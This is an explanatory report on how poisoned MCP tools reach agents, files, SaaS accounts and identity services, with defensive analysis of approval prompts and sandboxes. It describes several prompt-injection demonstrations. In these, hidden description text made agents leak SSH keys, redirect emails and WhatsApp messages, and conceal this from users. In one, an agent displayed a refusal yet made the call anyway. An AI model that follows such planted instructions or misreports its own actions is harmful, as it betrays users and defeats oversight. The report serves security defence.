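# What a poisoned AI tool can reach: agent software, files, SaaS applications and identity services

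## What is a poisoned tool, and what is it connected to?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, with some freedom to choose which tool to call and when. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like look up the weather or search a mailbox. Outside companies and hobbyists write many of them and can keep changing them after the user installs them. A poisoned tool is one built or altered to work against the person whose agent uses it. Its reach is everything an attacker can then read, change or call, either directly or with credentials found along the way.

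Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP had become the de facto standard for connecting AI services to tools and data by May 2026, when the US National Security Agency issued its guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Attackers can also poison tools that don't use MCP, but the protocol's settled names for the parts involved make the rest easier to follow.

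### One request, there and back

The host is the AI application the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor. Inside it, each MCP client manages the connection to exactly one MCP server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it can run on the user's machine or on somebody else's. The code editor Visual Studio Code, for instance, can use a local server for files alongside a remote one run by the software company Sentry. The model exchanges text with the host and has no connection of its own to any server.

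The running example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* is a user who wants to know the weather in San Francisco. Before the user types anything, each client requests a list of tools from its server, which returns each tool's name, plain-language description and expected inputs. The weather tool's description is a single line about current weather for any location worldwide. The host merges the lists from all the servers into one registry and gives it to the model.

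Then the user asks the question. With the question and the registry in its context (the text it works from), the model produces a call to the weather tool, with San Francisco as the location and Fahrenheit as the unit. The host intercepts the call and hands it to the right client, which sends it to the server. The server runs the tool and returns a line of text (68 degrees, partly cloudy). The host adds this line to the conversation, and the model writes its answer.

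So text from outsiders enters the context twice, once as the tool description and once as the result. The description is the easier one to overlook. It is present whether or not the model ever calls the tool, next to the descriptions from every other server. (Hosts with a great many servers can load descriptions as the need arises, so this does not hold for every tool at every moment.)

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and that the host keeps the full history and enforces these boundaries. This restricts what a server receives, but not the effect of what it sends. If the description from one server contains an instruction, the model can act on it using a tool from another server, without either server seeing into the other.

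The remaining check is human approval. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a human should always be able to deny a tool call, and the client should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. In a technical standard, "should" is a recommendation, weaker than "must", and the protocol cannot force a host to comply. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes human approval as the primary defence against harmful agent actions, and often the only one.

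### Tokens, scopes and the confused deputy

A weather lookup needs no password, but a mail tool needs access to a user's mailbox. It usually gets that access through an OAuth access token, a digital pass that lets a program act on an account without knowing its password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to print photos stored on a photo-sharing site. The user signs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token. The token has a lifetime and a scope, which is the set of permissions it grants. If the scope covers only viewing photos, the printing service can fetch them but can't delete them. Some programs also receive a refresh token, which they can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.

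MCP servers that require authorization rely on bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so it matters where they are stored. For a remote server, the client attaches the token or key to its requests, so the user's side has to store it, often in a plain file. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a client configuration file that typically stores the credentials for other MCP servers. Some servers connect users to a third company's service and hold a separate token for that service. A local server may hold no token and still have broad access, because it runs with the same privileges as the client. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says clients should warn users about this access before starting a local server.

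The agent can use the mailbox even if the token never appears in the model's context, so an attacker who steers the agent doesn't have to steal the token to access the mailbox.

Long before language models, computer scientists called this problem the confused deputy: someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its engineers had given a compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information without anyone having broken in. The compiler had one authority from its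 user and another from the company, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using.

Hardy's remedy was to tie each permission to the specific file it was meant for, so that the compiler would write its debugging output only by the user's authority. It is not obvious how to do the same inside a language model. In NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes the technology as an "inherently confusable deputy", since a model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. A designer can still limit the authority that the agent holds. (MCP's own security guidance also uses "confused deputy" for a narrower flaw, in which an attacker exploits a go-between server's sign-in process to skip the user's consent.)

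### What counts as poisoning

The term "tool poisoning" has a narrow and a broad meaning. The narrow meaning, from an April 2025 disclosure by the security company Invariant Labs, is malicious instructions in a tool's description that the model receives but the user does not see. The broad meaning is any malicious change to a tool, including its code. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses the broad meaning in its entry for technique AML.T0110, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*. The entry covers built-in tools as well as those available through MCP, and its examples are altered parameters or descriptions, hidden logic and redirected outputs. It lists the aim as persistence, a lasting hold on what the agent does.

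Strictly, AML.T0110 covers benign tools that an attacker compromises once they are part of the agent's environment. MITRE has a separate entry, *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, for tools that their author made malicious before anyone installed them. The distinction matters to an investigator working out when an attack began, but to the user both are poisoned tools. Some cases don't fit neatly into either entry. Postmark, an email delivery company, reported that someone had impersonated it with a fake MCP package, built trust over 15 versions and then added a backdoor that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. The package was fake from the start, but it did not steal emails until version 1.0.16.

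A poisoned description works only if the model follows its instructions, but the attack can then use any tools and permissions the agent has. Poisoned code runs whenever its server starts or the agent calls the tool, however well the model behaves, but it can directly reach only what its own process can access. That may be most of the disk on a user's laptop, while on a vendor's remote machine it is the data the agent sends and any tokens the server holds.

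A rug pull is a malicious change made after the user has approved the tool. In a harmless version, a user approves a weather tool on Monday, and on Thursday its operator rewrites the description so that every forecast ends by recommending one brand of umbrella. MCP makes this easy because tool lists are meant to change. A client can subscribe to notices of changes, and in the documentation's example the host responds to a notice by fetching the new list and updating the model's tools at once, without going back to the user. Since July 2026 clients can also keep a copy of the list, but only for as long as the server permits, according to Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026). Keeping a copy saves traffic but does not freeze the version the user approved. The NSA also found that, in practice, a server the user already trusts can often change its capabilities or its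 access to data without any new approval.

In tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses a different, trusted tool. For example, a calculator's description might also ask for a joke at the end of every message sent with a separate mail tool. The agent then adds the joke to the user's emails, even though the calculator never ran. The mail tool itself is unaltered, so inspecting it would reveal nothing wrong. Some writers use the term differently, and Gaire and colleagues apply "shadowing" to servers that mimic trusted ones to attract their calls. This is impersonation, and it exploits the fact that tool names have to be unique only within a single server, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search".

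### Four kinds of case

There are at least four types of agent security failure, and they need different fixes, though news reports tend to group them together.

| Kind of case | What the attacker controls | Must the model follow a planted instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | The tool's description or its code | Yes for a description, no for code |
| Hidden instructions in content | A document, web page or message that a sound tool fetches | Yes |
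| Software flaw | Input to a program that has a bug | No |
| Vendor credential theft | Tokens or keys that the tool's vendor holds | No |

Hidden instructions in content closely resemble a poisoned description. Both are forms of prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model will process, but they differ in who wrote the text. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* is a separate technique in which the attacker leaves malicious content where an agent's tool will retrieve it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, relayed the British agency's example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV telling the screening software to approve it for interview. The tool that opens the CV works correctly, so removing or replacing it would not help, because the next tool would deliver the same text.

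The NSA guidance includes an ordinary software flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers during development. The program didn't verify its input, so a crafted message could make it run an attacker's commands. The attacker didn't need to mislead a model or tamper with a tool. The developers fixed the bug, CVE-2025-49596, in version 0.14.1.

Vendor credential theft also leaves the tool unchanged. The company behind a tool may hold tokens for thousands of customers' accounts, and a thief who copies them can access the mail or storage service without involving the agent. The damage depends on what the tokens permit. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes a stolen token with blanket permissions over files, databases and administration. Its holder could access data unrelated to the task the user first approved, without prompting the user again.

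The boundaries between these categories are not official. The *MCP Top 10*, a beta list from the open software security project OWASP, has separate entries for tool poisoning, supply-chain tampering, command injection and exposed secrets. The fake Postmark package would fit the supply-chain entry at least as well as the poisoning one. An incident can also belong to two categories. For example, someone who steals a vendor's publishing account and uses it to alter the vendor's tool has committed credential theft and then tool poisoning.

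### Four places a compromise can reach

A poisoned tool's nearest connection is to the client and the host around it. Here an attacker gains influence over what the agent does next, and the most valuable targets are the agent's other tools. According to MITRE's *AI Agent Tool*, attackers target such tools because compromising an agent can give them broad access to the victim's system through everything else the agent can call. The conversation is also at risk. A server normally receives only the inputs for its own tool, but a manipulated model can put far more into those inputs than the task requires.

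Poisoned code in a local server can open any file the user's account can open, unless the host confines it. A poisoned tool description can reach files only if the agent can read them, as coding agents usually can. The attacker can then read, alter or delete documents and source code, and may well obtain the keys and configuration files that hold credentials for other systems.

SaaS applications are programs that people use over the internet, such as mail, accounting or code hosting. An attacker's gains in one of them depend on the token's scopes. The NSA found that users gave the MCP server for GitHub, a code-hosting service, blanket access, so its tools could obtain read and write permission across private and public repositories. A compromised tool could copy private material into a public repository. Such changes take place under the user's name on the service's computers, so wiping the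 user's laptop does not undo them.

The identity service is the furthest from the poisoned tool, but its compromise could be the most serious. Systems such as Google Workspace and Microsoft Entra sign in users and programs and issue the tokens that other systems accept. Hardt notes that a single authorization server can issue tokens for many separate services, so an attacker with administrative control of one could create access to applications the agent was never connected to. To get that control, the attacker needs a token or an account with rights over the identity service. A stolen token limited to one mailbox opens only that mailbox, until the token expires or somebody revokes it.

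## How does one poisoned tool affect the client and the other tools?

A poisoned tool reaches the host first, because the host passes the tool's text to the model. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined four hosts: the code editors Cursor and Windsurf, the chat program Claude Desktop, and Cline, a coding assistant that runs inside an editor. Each host sends the model one list that merges the servers' tools with the host's own built-in tools, such as one that reads files. So a server that offers only trivia can send text to a model that also has a file reader and a mail tool.

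A poisoned tool can also expose the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a poisoned tool description that has no effect until the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you". The model then forwards every message up to that point to the attacker. Those messages may include an access key or the name of an unannounced project that the user pasted earlier while working with a different server.

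The host's configuration file is a target too, because it lists the servers and often holds their credentials. Trail of Bits, a security company, found that many MCP programs store long-term keys for third-party services in plain text on the local disk, often in files that any account on the machine can read. In April 2025 Invariant Labs showed that a poisoned tool could steal such a file through Cursor. Its researchers connected a tool for adding two numbers, whose description contained a hidden instruction, and asked for a sum. The agent read the configuration file and a private key, then sent the contents to the tool's server along with the two numbers.

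### The redirected emails

Invariant Labs ran a second experiment to see whether one server could change what another server's tool did. The researchers again used Cursor, now with two servers. One was trusted and could send email. The other belonged to the "attacker" and offered the same kind of bogus arithmetic tool, but the text hidden in its description was now about the mail tool. When the user asked Cursor to send an email, the agent addressed it to the attacker, even though the user had explicitly named someone else.

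The user saw the agent send an email with the email tool, as requested. The arithmetic tool never ran, so it did not appear in the session log. The wrong address appeared only in the email tool's inputs, and the agent did not mention it in its replies.

The mail server also had no reason to reject the request, which was valid and came from the right user's agent. An email address doesn't show who chose it. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the misused authority belonged to a tool the attacker had never tampered with.

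### The WhatsApp message

Six days later, Invariant Labs published *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), a demonstration that combined shadowing with a rug pull. The trusted server lets the agent read and send messages through the user's WhatsApp account. The attacker's server offers a tool that returns a random fact of the day.

At installation, the fact tool had a harmless one-line description, and the user approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description containing instructions about the WhatsApp tool. The host accepted the new text without asking the user again. When the user next sent a message, the agent changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added the chat history already in its context.

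Cursor asked for confirmation before sending the message, but the dialog appeared to show only "Hi" because the stolen text was off to the right and the interface hid the scrollbar. The recipient appeared only as a phone number, which someone who relies on a contact list might well not recognise. A careful user could have found the stolen text by scrolling sideways, but people have little reason to scroll when a message seems to be two letters long.

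WhatsApp's encryption didn't help because the agent was sending from the user's own account. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox (a confined environment that limits what a program can access) wouldn't have helped either, because the server only had to supply a tool description.

Invariant Labs then tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the target a WhatsApp message containing planted instructions. This version, a case of "hidden instructions in content", was somewhat harder. The researchers had to adapt their text to the place where it would appear, and they obtained the user's contacts rather than the chat history. They suggested that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions. But Li and Gao found that false error messages returned by a malicious tool worked more often than poisoned descriptions. The two findings may be compatible, because handling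 a tool's error messages is a normal part of using it, whereas a stranger's chat message is one item in a long list.

### Why the approval prompts failed

In these demonstrations the user could refuse any tool call, as the protocol recommends. The trouble was what the host put on the screen.

The risk starts when the user first adds a server, often after seeing only a simplified description of each tool. Some hosts list only the server's name, its connection status and an on-off switch. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Cline and the command-line version of Claude show descriptions on their setup pages, but that important information becomes hard to see once the tools are running.

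In both attacks, the only visible evidence was in the tool inputs. In Invariant Labs' arithmetic test, Cursor's dialog showed a summarised tool name, and even its extended view left out part of the input. Li and Gao found that every host they tested except Cline collapsed inputs and results by default. After a redirected email, the user would see only a confirmation that it had been sent. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline showed every input in their approval dialogs, but the user had to scroll sideways to read a long one. People who approve dozens of calls a day tend to stop reading the inputs.

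Approvals also become outdated, because hosts accept changed tool descriptions without a new check. Li and Gao point out that the code can change too, because one common way of launching a local server downloads its newest version each time. Invariant Labs recommended that hosts pin each tool to the version the user approved.

Cursor could run a different tool from the one the model had chosen. Li and Gao connected two servers that each offered an email tool with the same name. Cursor added the server's name to each tool to tell them apart, but ignored that label when it made the call and ran the tool from whichever server came first in the configuration file. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue. It could also be a security issue for a user with one trusted and one hostile mail server, because if the hostile server were listed first, its tool would run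 even when the model had chosen the trusted one.

Approval prompts can mislead users about actions as well as tools. Adversa AI's *SymJack* describes five coding agents whose users could add a hostile server to the configuration by approving what looked like a harmless file copy. Some users see no prompt, because hosts offer an auto-run mode that executes tools without requiring approval.

### Do some hosts resist better?

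Two groups of researchers have compared hosts directly, and they disagree about what matters most.

Li and Gao tested their four hosts with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Claude Desktop supported only the Claude model. They ran each attack five times for each pairing of host and model. The table shows how many of the five runs succeeded when a poisoned description targeted tools from the user's servers, which act with the user's credentials.

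| Host | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Windsurf | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Desktop | not supported | 1 | not supported |
| Cline | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Five runs can show that an attack is possible, which was the aim, but a difference between three and four successes means very little. The larger differences are mostly between models. When the description targeted the host's built-in tools instead, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all five runs in every host that supported them, while GPT-4o complied in as few as one run in Windsurf and as many as four in Cursor. Gemini sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal in its displayed reasoning but still followed them. Li and Gao conclude that the model's behaviour largely determines the result, because the hosts do not independently check the calls it produces.

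When repeated, the email-shadowing attack worked in most pairings of model and client in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, and failed in one, GPT-4o in Windsurf. Claude Desktop blocked some of the calls, but in other runs it displayed a refusal message and made the call anyway.

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested seven applications, which they and many other writers call "clients", with four poisoned tools each. The first tool was meant to make the agent read sensitive files and pass on their contents. The second was presented as having priority over all other tools so that it could log their use. The third was meant to produce a link with a concealed destination, and the fourth to make the agent download and run a script. The researchers graded a result "unsafe" if the attack succeeded undetected, "partial" if it went ahead with warnings or limitations, and "safe" if the application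 prevented it.

| Application and version | File reading | Logging | Misleading link | Remote script | Visibility of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor 1.6.45 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Low |
| Cline 3.34.0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | High |
| Continue 1.2.10 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | Partial |
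| Claude Code 2.0.25 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | Partial |
| Langflow 1.7 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial | Low |

Cursor did by far the worst. In the logging test, its agent called the malicious tool before the legitimate ones and recorded the user's prompts, the tool names and the times over several sessions. The logging did not require a flaw in any of the monitored tools.

The paper names Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure, but its results make the top of the ranking much less clear. Claude Desktop, Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code all have three safe results and one partial. Cline has an unsafe result because it would run a remote script on explicit instruction if the web address didn't look suspicious. The paper's conclusion gives Claude Desktop an attack success rate of 0%, although the results mark its logging test as partial. That failure was fairly mild, since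 the logging tool ran only if the user asked for it. Some of the "safe" grades are also less impressive than they look. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers could not produce a disguised link.

Huang and colleagues offer thin evidence for their claim that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They argue that the same model gave different results in different applications. But Cursor, the outlier, ran several models under its default setting, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of the client. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had identical totals. The researchers themselves attribute many of the refusals to the model.

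Claude Desktop and Cline followed file-reading instructions in every one of Li and Gao's runs with Claude Sonnet 4, but both refused in the later study's tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model. The newer model is the simplest explanation, although the hosts may also have changed and the tests were not identical. If the newer model is the reason, the protection comes from the model, and a user who selects a weaker one in the same host could lose it without changing any setting that looks security-related.

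The host does control what appears on screen and how calls are checked. Five of the seven applications did not automatically validate tool descriptions, and the other two did some validation. Both studies describe 2025 software, so they can't be used to rank current releases. At least one flaw from that period, involving the configuration file, has a confirmed fix.

### Changes that outlast the session

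Removing a server takes its tools off the host's list. However, Li and Gao found that when a user reopened an old conversation, all four hosts could still try to call a removed server's tools, though the calls failed. A changed configuration is more serious because the host reads it at every start and launches the programs listed there.

Cursor could load such a configuration from a project folder, which a team might share through a code repository. The first time a user opened the project, Cursor asked them to approve each server entry. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name and never checked whether the contents had changed. An attacker who could edit the file could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and later replace the program it started. Cursor would then run the replacement without asking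 again, every time the colleague opened the project.

The attacker needed write access to the shared repository or to the victim's machine, according to Cursor's own advisory. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. People with write access to a team's repository are usually colleagues, or someone who has taken over a colleague's account, which may explain why the score is not higher for an attack that runs code on another person's computer. Cursor started the program itself, without involving the model, so a model that refused every suspicious instruction would not have prevented the attack.

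Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025. Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. The release notes did not specifically mention the problem, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

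This repair covers only the entry that starts a server. It would not have stopped the WhatsApp demonstration, where the server changed its description after launch and the entry stayed the same. It also doesn't help when an entry always fetches the newest version of a package, because the code can change after the user approves the entry.

### The file in the Downloads folder

On October 22, 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, reported a case in which an attack reached the configuration by a different route. Its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a known malicious package. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the instruction to install it to a text file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. AGENTS.md is a standard name for project instructions that coding agents read when they start work in a folder.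 This one was written for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and looked like ordinary engineering notes.

This case began with a file, and the poisoned tool came later. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the file contained an instruction to register a new tool server in Codex's settings, and that this entry would install the malicious package. Because those settings apply to the whole machine, once the entry was in place, later Codex sessions would load it in any folder, including projects unrelated to Downloads.

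Forever Security blocked the installation before any code ran, and nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers showed that a web page could have delivered it, since browsers can save a file to Downloads without a click. David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tested this and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved files there by default without asking, though with a notification, while Brave asked first. The user also has to start an agent in that folder. Markovic (2026) adds in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

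In Forever Security's tests, Codex carried out the instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those runs used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Markovic reports that Codex changed its settings before installing the package, so a security product that blocks only the package could leave the malicious entry in the settings for the next session.

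The researchers also wrote their own file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which they found much harder to fool. A different attack worked in about half the attempts. It changed a setting so that the agent's traffic, including the user's login token, went to a server the researchers controlled. The 90% and 50% figures come from different attacks, so they don't measure how much safer one agent is than the other.

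It is hard to tell how many people are exposed. Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but those customers are companies, and a company could presumably be counted if only one employee does so. David could not check the figure independently. The confirmed evidence from the field consists of one file on one customer's machine.

Forever Security says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Vendors seem to take a similar view of lasting folder approvals. According to Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, researchers reported in February 2026 that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all keep a folder approved in later sessions, and all three companies closed the report without a fix.

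But a host can put a check between reading a file of instructions and rewriting the list of servers. Cursor has prompted users about changed server entries since version 1.3. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve the kind of settings change that Forever Security tested. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had shipped three patches in six months against attacks through configuration files, and that such files usually trigger Claude Code's warning about trusting a folder. The same article describes a newer attack that avoids the warning by putting its instructions in a project's README, the introductory text file that nearly every code repository has.

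## What can it reach on the computer itself?

A host runs a local server listed in its configuration as a program on the user's computer, and that program can open files itself. A poisoned tool can also reach files through an agent that already has a file reader. Both routes can lead to the same file, but a defence against one can fail to block the other at all.

### Two routes to a file

In the first route, the attacker's text gets the model to read a file with a tool it already has, which may be the host's built-in file reader or a shell, a program that runs typed commands on the computer. The poisoned server does not access the disk itself, so it can run on a remote machine. The attack fails if the model ignores the instruction or the agent lacks permission to open the file. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* warns that planted instructions in a chat can expose access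 tokens and confidential files, or run code without the user's explicit consent.

In the second route, the server's own code opens the file. A local server is an ordinary program running under the user's account, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists local servers among the processes that "run with your full access". Poisoned code can start reading files as soon as the host launches it, without the model's help. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to language models, also relied on code and did not need to persuade a model.

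A model that refuses every suspicious instruction therefore doesn't protect against the second route, which doesn't involve an instruction. Scanning tool descriptions doesn't either, since a server with malicious code can have an accurate description. Confining the server to one folder limits what its code can open, but it doesn't stop the first route, in which the agent opens the file and hands over the contents.

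Even a restriction on the agent may cover only one of the ways it can read files. Claude Code users can block sandboxed shell commands from reading a folder, but that rule does not stop the built-in Read tool, which follows separate permission rules. A user who blocks a folder in the sandbox settings could reasonably think it is blocked everywhere.

### The private key and the configuration file

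The best-known example of the first route is an April 2025 experiment in which Invariant Labs used a tool for adding numbers to make Cursor disclose two files. The tool did add numbers, and its code never opened a file. But it also accepted a free-text note as a third input, and Invariant Labs had hidden instructions in the tool's description for the model to fill this note with the contents of Cursor's configuration file and the user's SSH private key.

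The description also contained instructions to explain the mathematics of addition at length and not to mention the files, so the agent explained addition to the user without warning them.

Sandboxing the server would not have helped, because the server received the files as input. Blocking network access for the agent's shell commands would not have helped either, because the data left in a tool call that the user had approved.

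Invariant Labs reported no success rate, so the experiment shows only that the disclosure was possible. But Li and Gao's later tests suggest it was not a fluke.

These two files matter more than most because they can give access to other systems. SSH is a standard way to log in to remote computers, and many developers also use it to reach their code hosting. The remote computer stores a public key and accepts anyone who can prove they have the matching private key. A thief who copies the private key can log in from anywhere, unless the owner protected it with a passphrase or the remote system requires further checks. Removing the poisoned tool doesn't end this access, because the thief no longer needs it.

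Exposing the configuration file can be worse, since its credentials may give access to several services at once. Invariant Labs gives the example of Zapier, a workflow platform that connects many online applications. A credential in that file could give the calculator's author access to the whole platform, even though a calculator needs none of those applications.

### Software flaws that widen access

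Bugs can give an attacker more access to files than a tool's author intended. Researchers published three important groups of these bugs in 2025 and early 2026. Nobody had tampered with the tools, so these were not cases of poisoning. A poisoned tool could trigger some of the bugs, but so could a web page or a document.

**The reference Git server.** Git is a program that records changes to the files in a folder, called a repository. Anthropic maintains a reference server that lets agents use Git, and other developers treat it as a model for their own. Users could restrict the server to one repository. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, reports that the server never compared this setting with the folder named in a request, so the agent could work in any repository on the machine (CVE-2025-68145). The agent could also turn any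 folder into a repository and read its contents (CVE-2025-68143).

The third flaw, CVE-2025-68144, let an attacker overwrite files. The server passed text from the model directly to Git, which could interpret it as an option instead of the name of a version to compare.

To exploit any of these flaws, an attacker had to get the model to read their instructions, for example in a README file. Cyata described the flaws as working in any configuration, but the most serious result, running code, required a second tool that could write files. Most AI code editors had one at the time. Reading a file only brought its contents into the model's context, so the attacker still needed a way to get them out.

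The Hacker News (2026) lists CVE-2025-68144 at 8.1 out of 10 under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 6.4 under version 4. MITRE's official record, published in December 2025, gives 6.3 under version 4. It rates the harm to the Git server itself as none and the harm to data on other systems as high, which fits a bug that affects the user's other files. CVE-2025-68145 scored 7.1 under version 3 and 6.3 under version 4.

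Anthropic initially marked Cyata's June 2025 report as informative, reopened it in July after a second report, and committed a fix on December 17. The server now rejects text that looks like an option and checks that any other text names a real version in the repository. The official record gives 2025.12.17 as the expected fix version, while Cyata and The Hacker News both give 2025.12.18, so requiring the later version is safer. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation in an assessment added to the record on December 18.

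The **mcp-remote** connector let early hosts, which could use only local servers, connect to remote ones. If a remote server requires a login, it sends the connector the address of a sign-in page to open in the user's browser. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) found that the connector opened this address without checking it properly, so a malicious server could send an address that made the user's computer run a command.

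The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, scored 9.6 under version 3 of CVSS. On Windows, JFrog's researchers could run any command they chose. On macOS and Linux they could start programs but had limited control over what those programs did. The attack took place during the connection, before the model had seen any tool descriptions. If the user connected to a trusted server without encryption, an attacker on the same local network could also exploit the flaw by altering the traffic.

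This flaw let a remote server run commands on the user's computer, even though people might reasonably choose a remote server to keep its author's code off their computer. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16.

**MCP Inspector.** The flaw in this testing program, CVE-2025-49596, had the least to do with poisoned tools. The Inspector has a web interface and a proxy, a go-between program that starts MCP servers on the developer's machine. The proxy did not check who was sending it requests. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) showed that a malicious website could send commands to the proxy through the developer's browser. The developer only had to visit the site while running the Inspector, which started automatically when developers followed the quickstart guide for Anthropic's Python software kit.

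INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw 9.4 under CVSS version 4 and lists the cause as missing authentication. Since version 0.14.1, the proxy has required a session token and rejected requests from websites not on its approved list. Before the fix, a successful attacker could run code under the developer's account, just as the creator of a poisoned local server can.

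### What sandboxes and containers stop

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a running program, such as which folders it can change and which internet addresses it can contact. A container gives the program a separate view of the disk, with only the folders the user chooses to share. A virtual machine also has its own operating system kernel, the core software that controls access to the hardware, so it isolates the program more strongly than a container does.

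These limits apply regardless of what the model decides or what a program's author intended. The folder setting in the Git server was weaker because it relied on the server's own code to enforce it, and the developers had left out the check. An operating system sandbox could have kept the server out of other folders despite the bug.

Sandboxes can also prevent some of the lasting changes to configuration files. Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from changing its settings and server lists, even in a project folder where they can change other files. Otherwise, a command could add a server that would start outside the sandbox. Cursor and Codex protect similar files in the project folder.

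However, a sandbox protects only against the programs inside it. According to Anthropic's comparison of isolation methods, Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands, but file tools and MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine. Running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine confines the file tools and local MCP servers too.

### What they leave open

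Anthropic warns that an isolated agent can still leak any data it can read if the isolation method permits outgoing traffic. Limiting traffic to approved sites reduces the risk, but a large site such as GitHub is a poor choice for the list because an attacker can have an account there too. A remote MCP server has to be reachable for its tools to work, so if that server is the poisoned one, the user has already approved the address the data will go to.

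Limits on file access and network access also depend on each other. An agent with open network access can send out any key it can read, and one with unlimited write access may be able to alter the system files that keep it off the network. Even a well-confined agent usually has to change the project it is working on, and any malicious code it adds there runs outside the sandbox when a developer runs the project on an ordinary machine.

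Credentials inside the sandbox are also at risk. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes running Codex in a development container with Codex's own sandbox switched off. A malicious project could then copy anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. The container would protect the rest of the laptop, but an attacker could use the stolen credentials from another computer.

One solution is to keep the real credential outside the sandbox. Claude Code can give shell commands a meaningless placeholder instead of a token. When a command sends a request to an approved site, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real token. GitHub says its coding assistant, Copilot, can do the same for local MCP servers. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes the secrets a user configures available while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts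 work.

Placeholders make a token hard to steal but do not prevent its misuse. Malicious code in the sandbox can still send a request to the approved site, and the proxy will add the real token. This is another confused deputy problem, since the proxy adds the token for any code in the sandbox. Placeholders are still much safer than giving the sandbox a token the attacker could copy, because the attacker loses access when the sandbox closes.

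### Default isolation in current coding agents

The NSA recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's controls and explicitly denying servers access to files and networks they do not need. The default settings of the main coding agents do not fully meet this recommendation, according to their makers' documentation in late 2026.

| Agent | Shell commands | Local MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
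| Claude Code | Sandbox off by default | Full access of the user's account |
| Codex | Sandbox on by default, with no network access and writes limited to the workspace | Not specified in OpenAI's security guide |
| Cursor | Network blocked by default inside the sandbox, but SSH keys readable | Calls reviewed separately from the shell sandbox |
| Visual Studio Code | Sandbox available, with network access open by default | Sandbox off by default, available on macOS and Linux |

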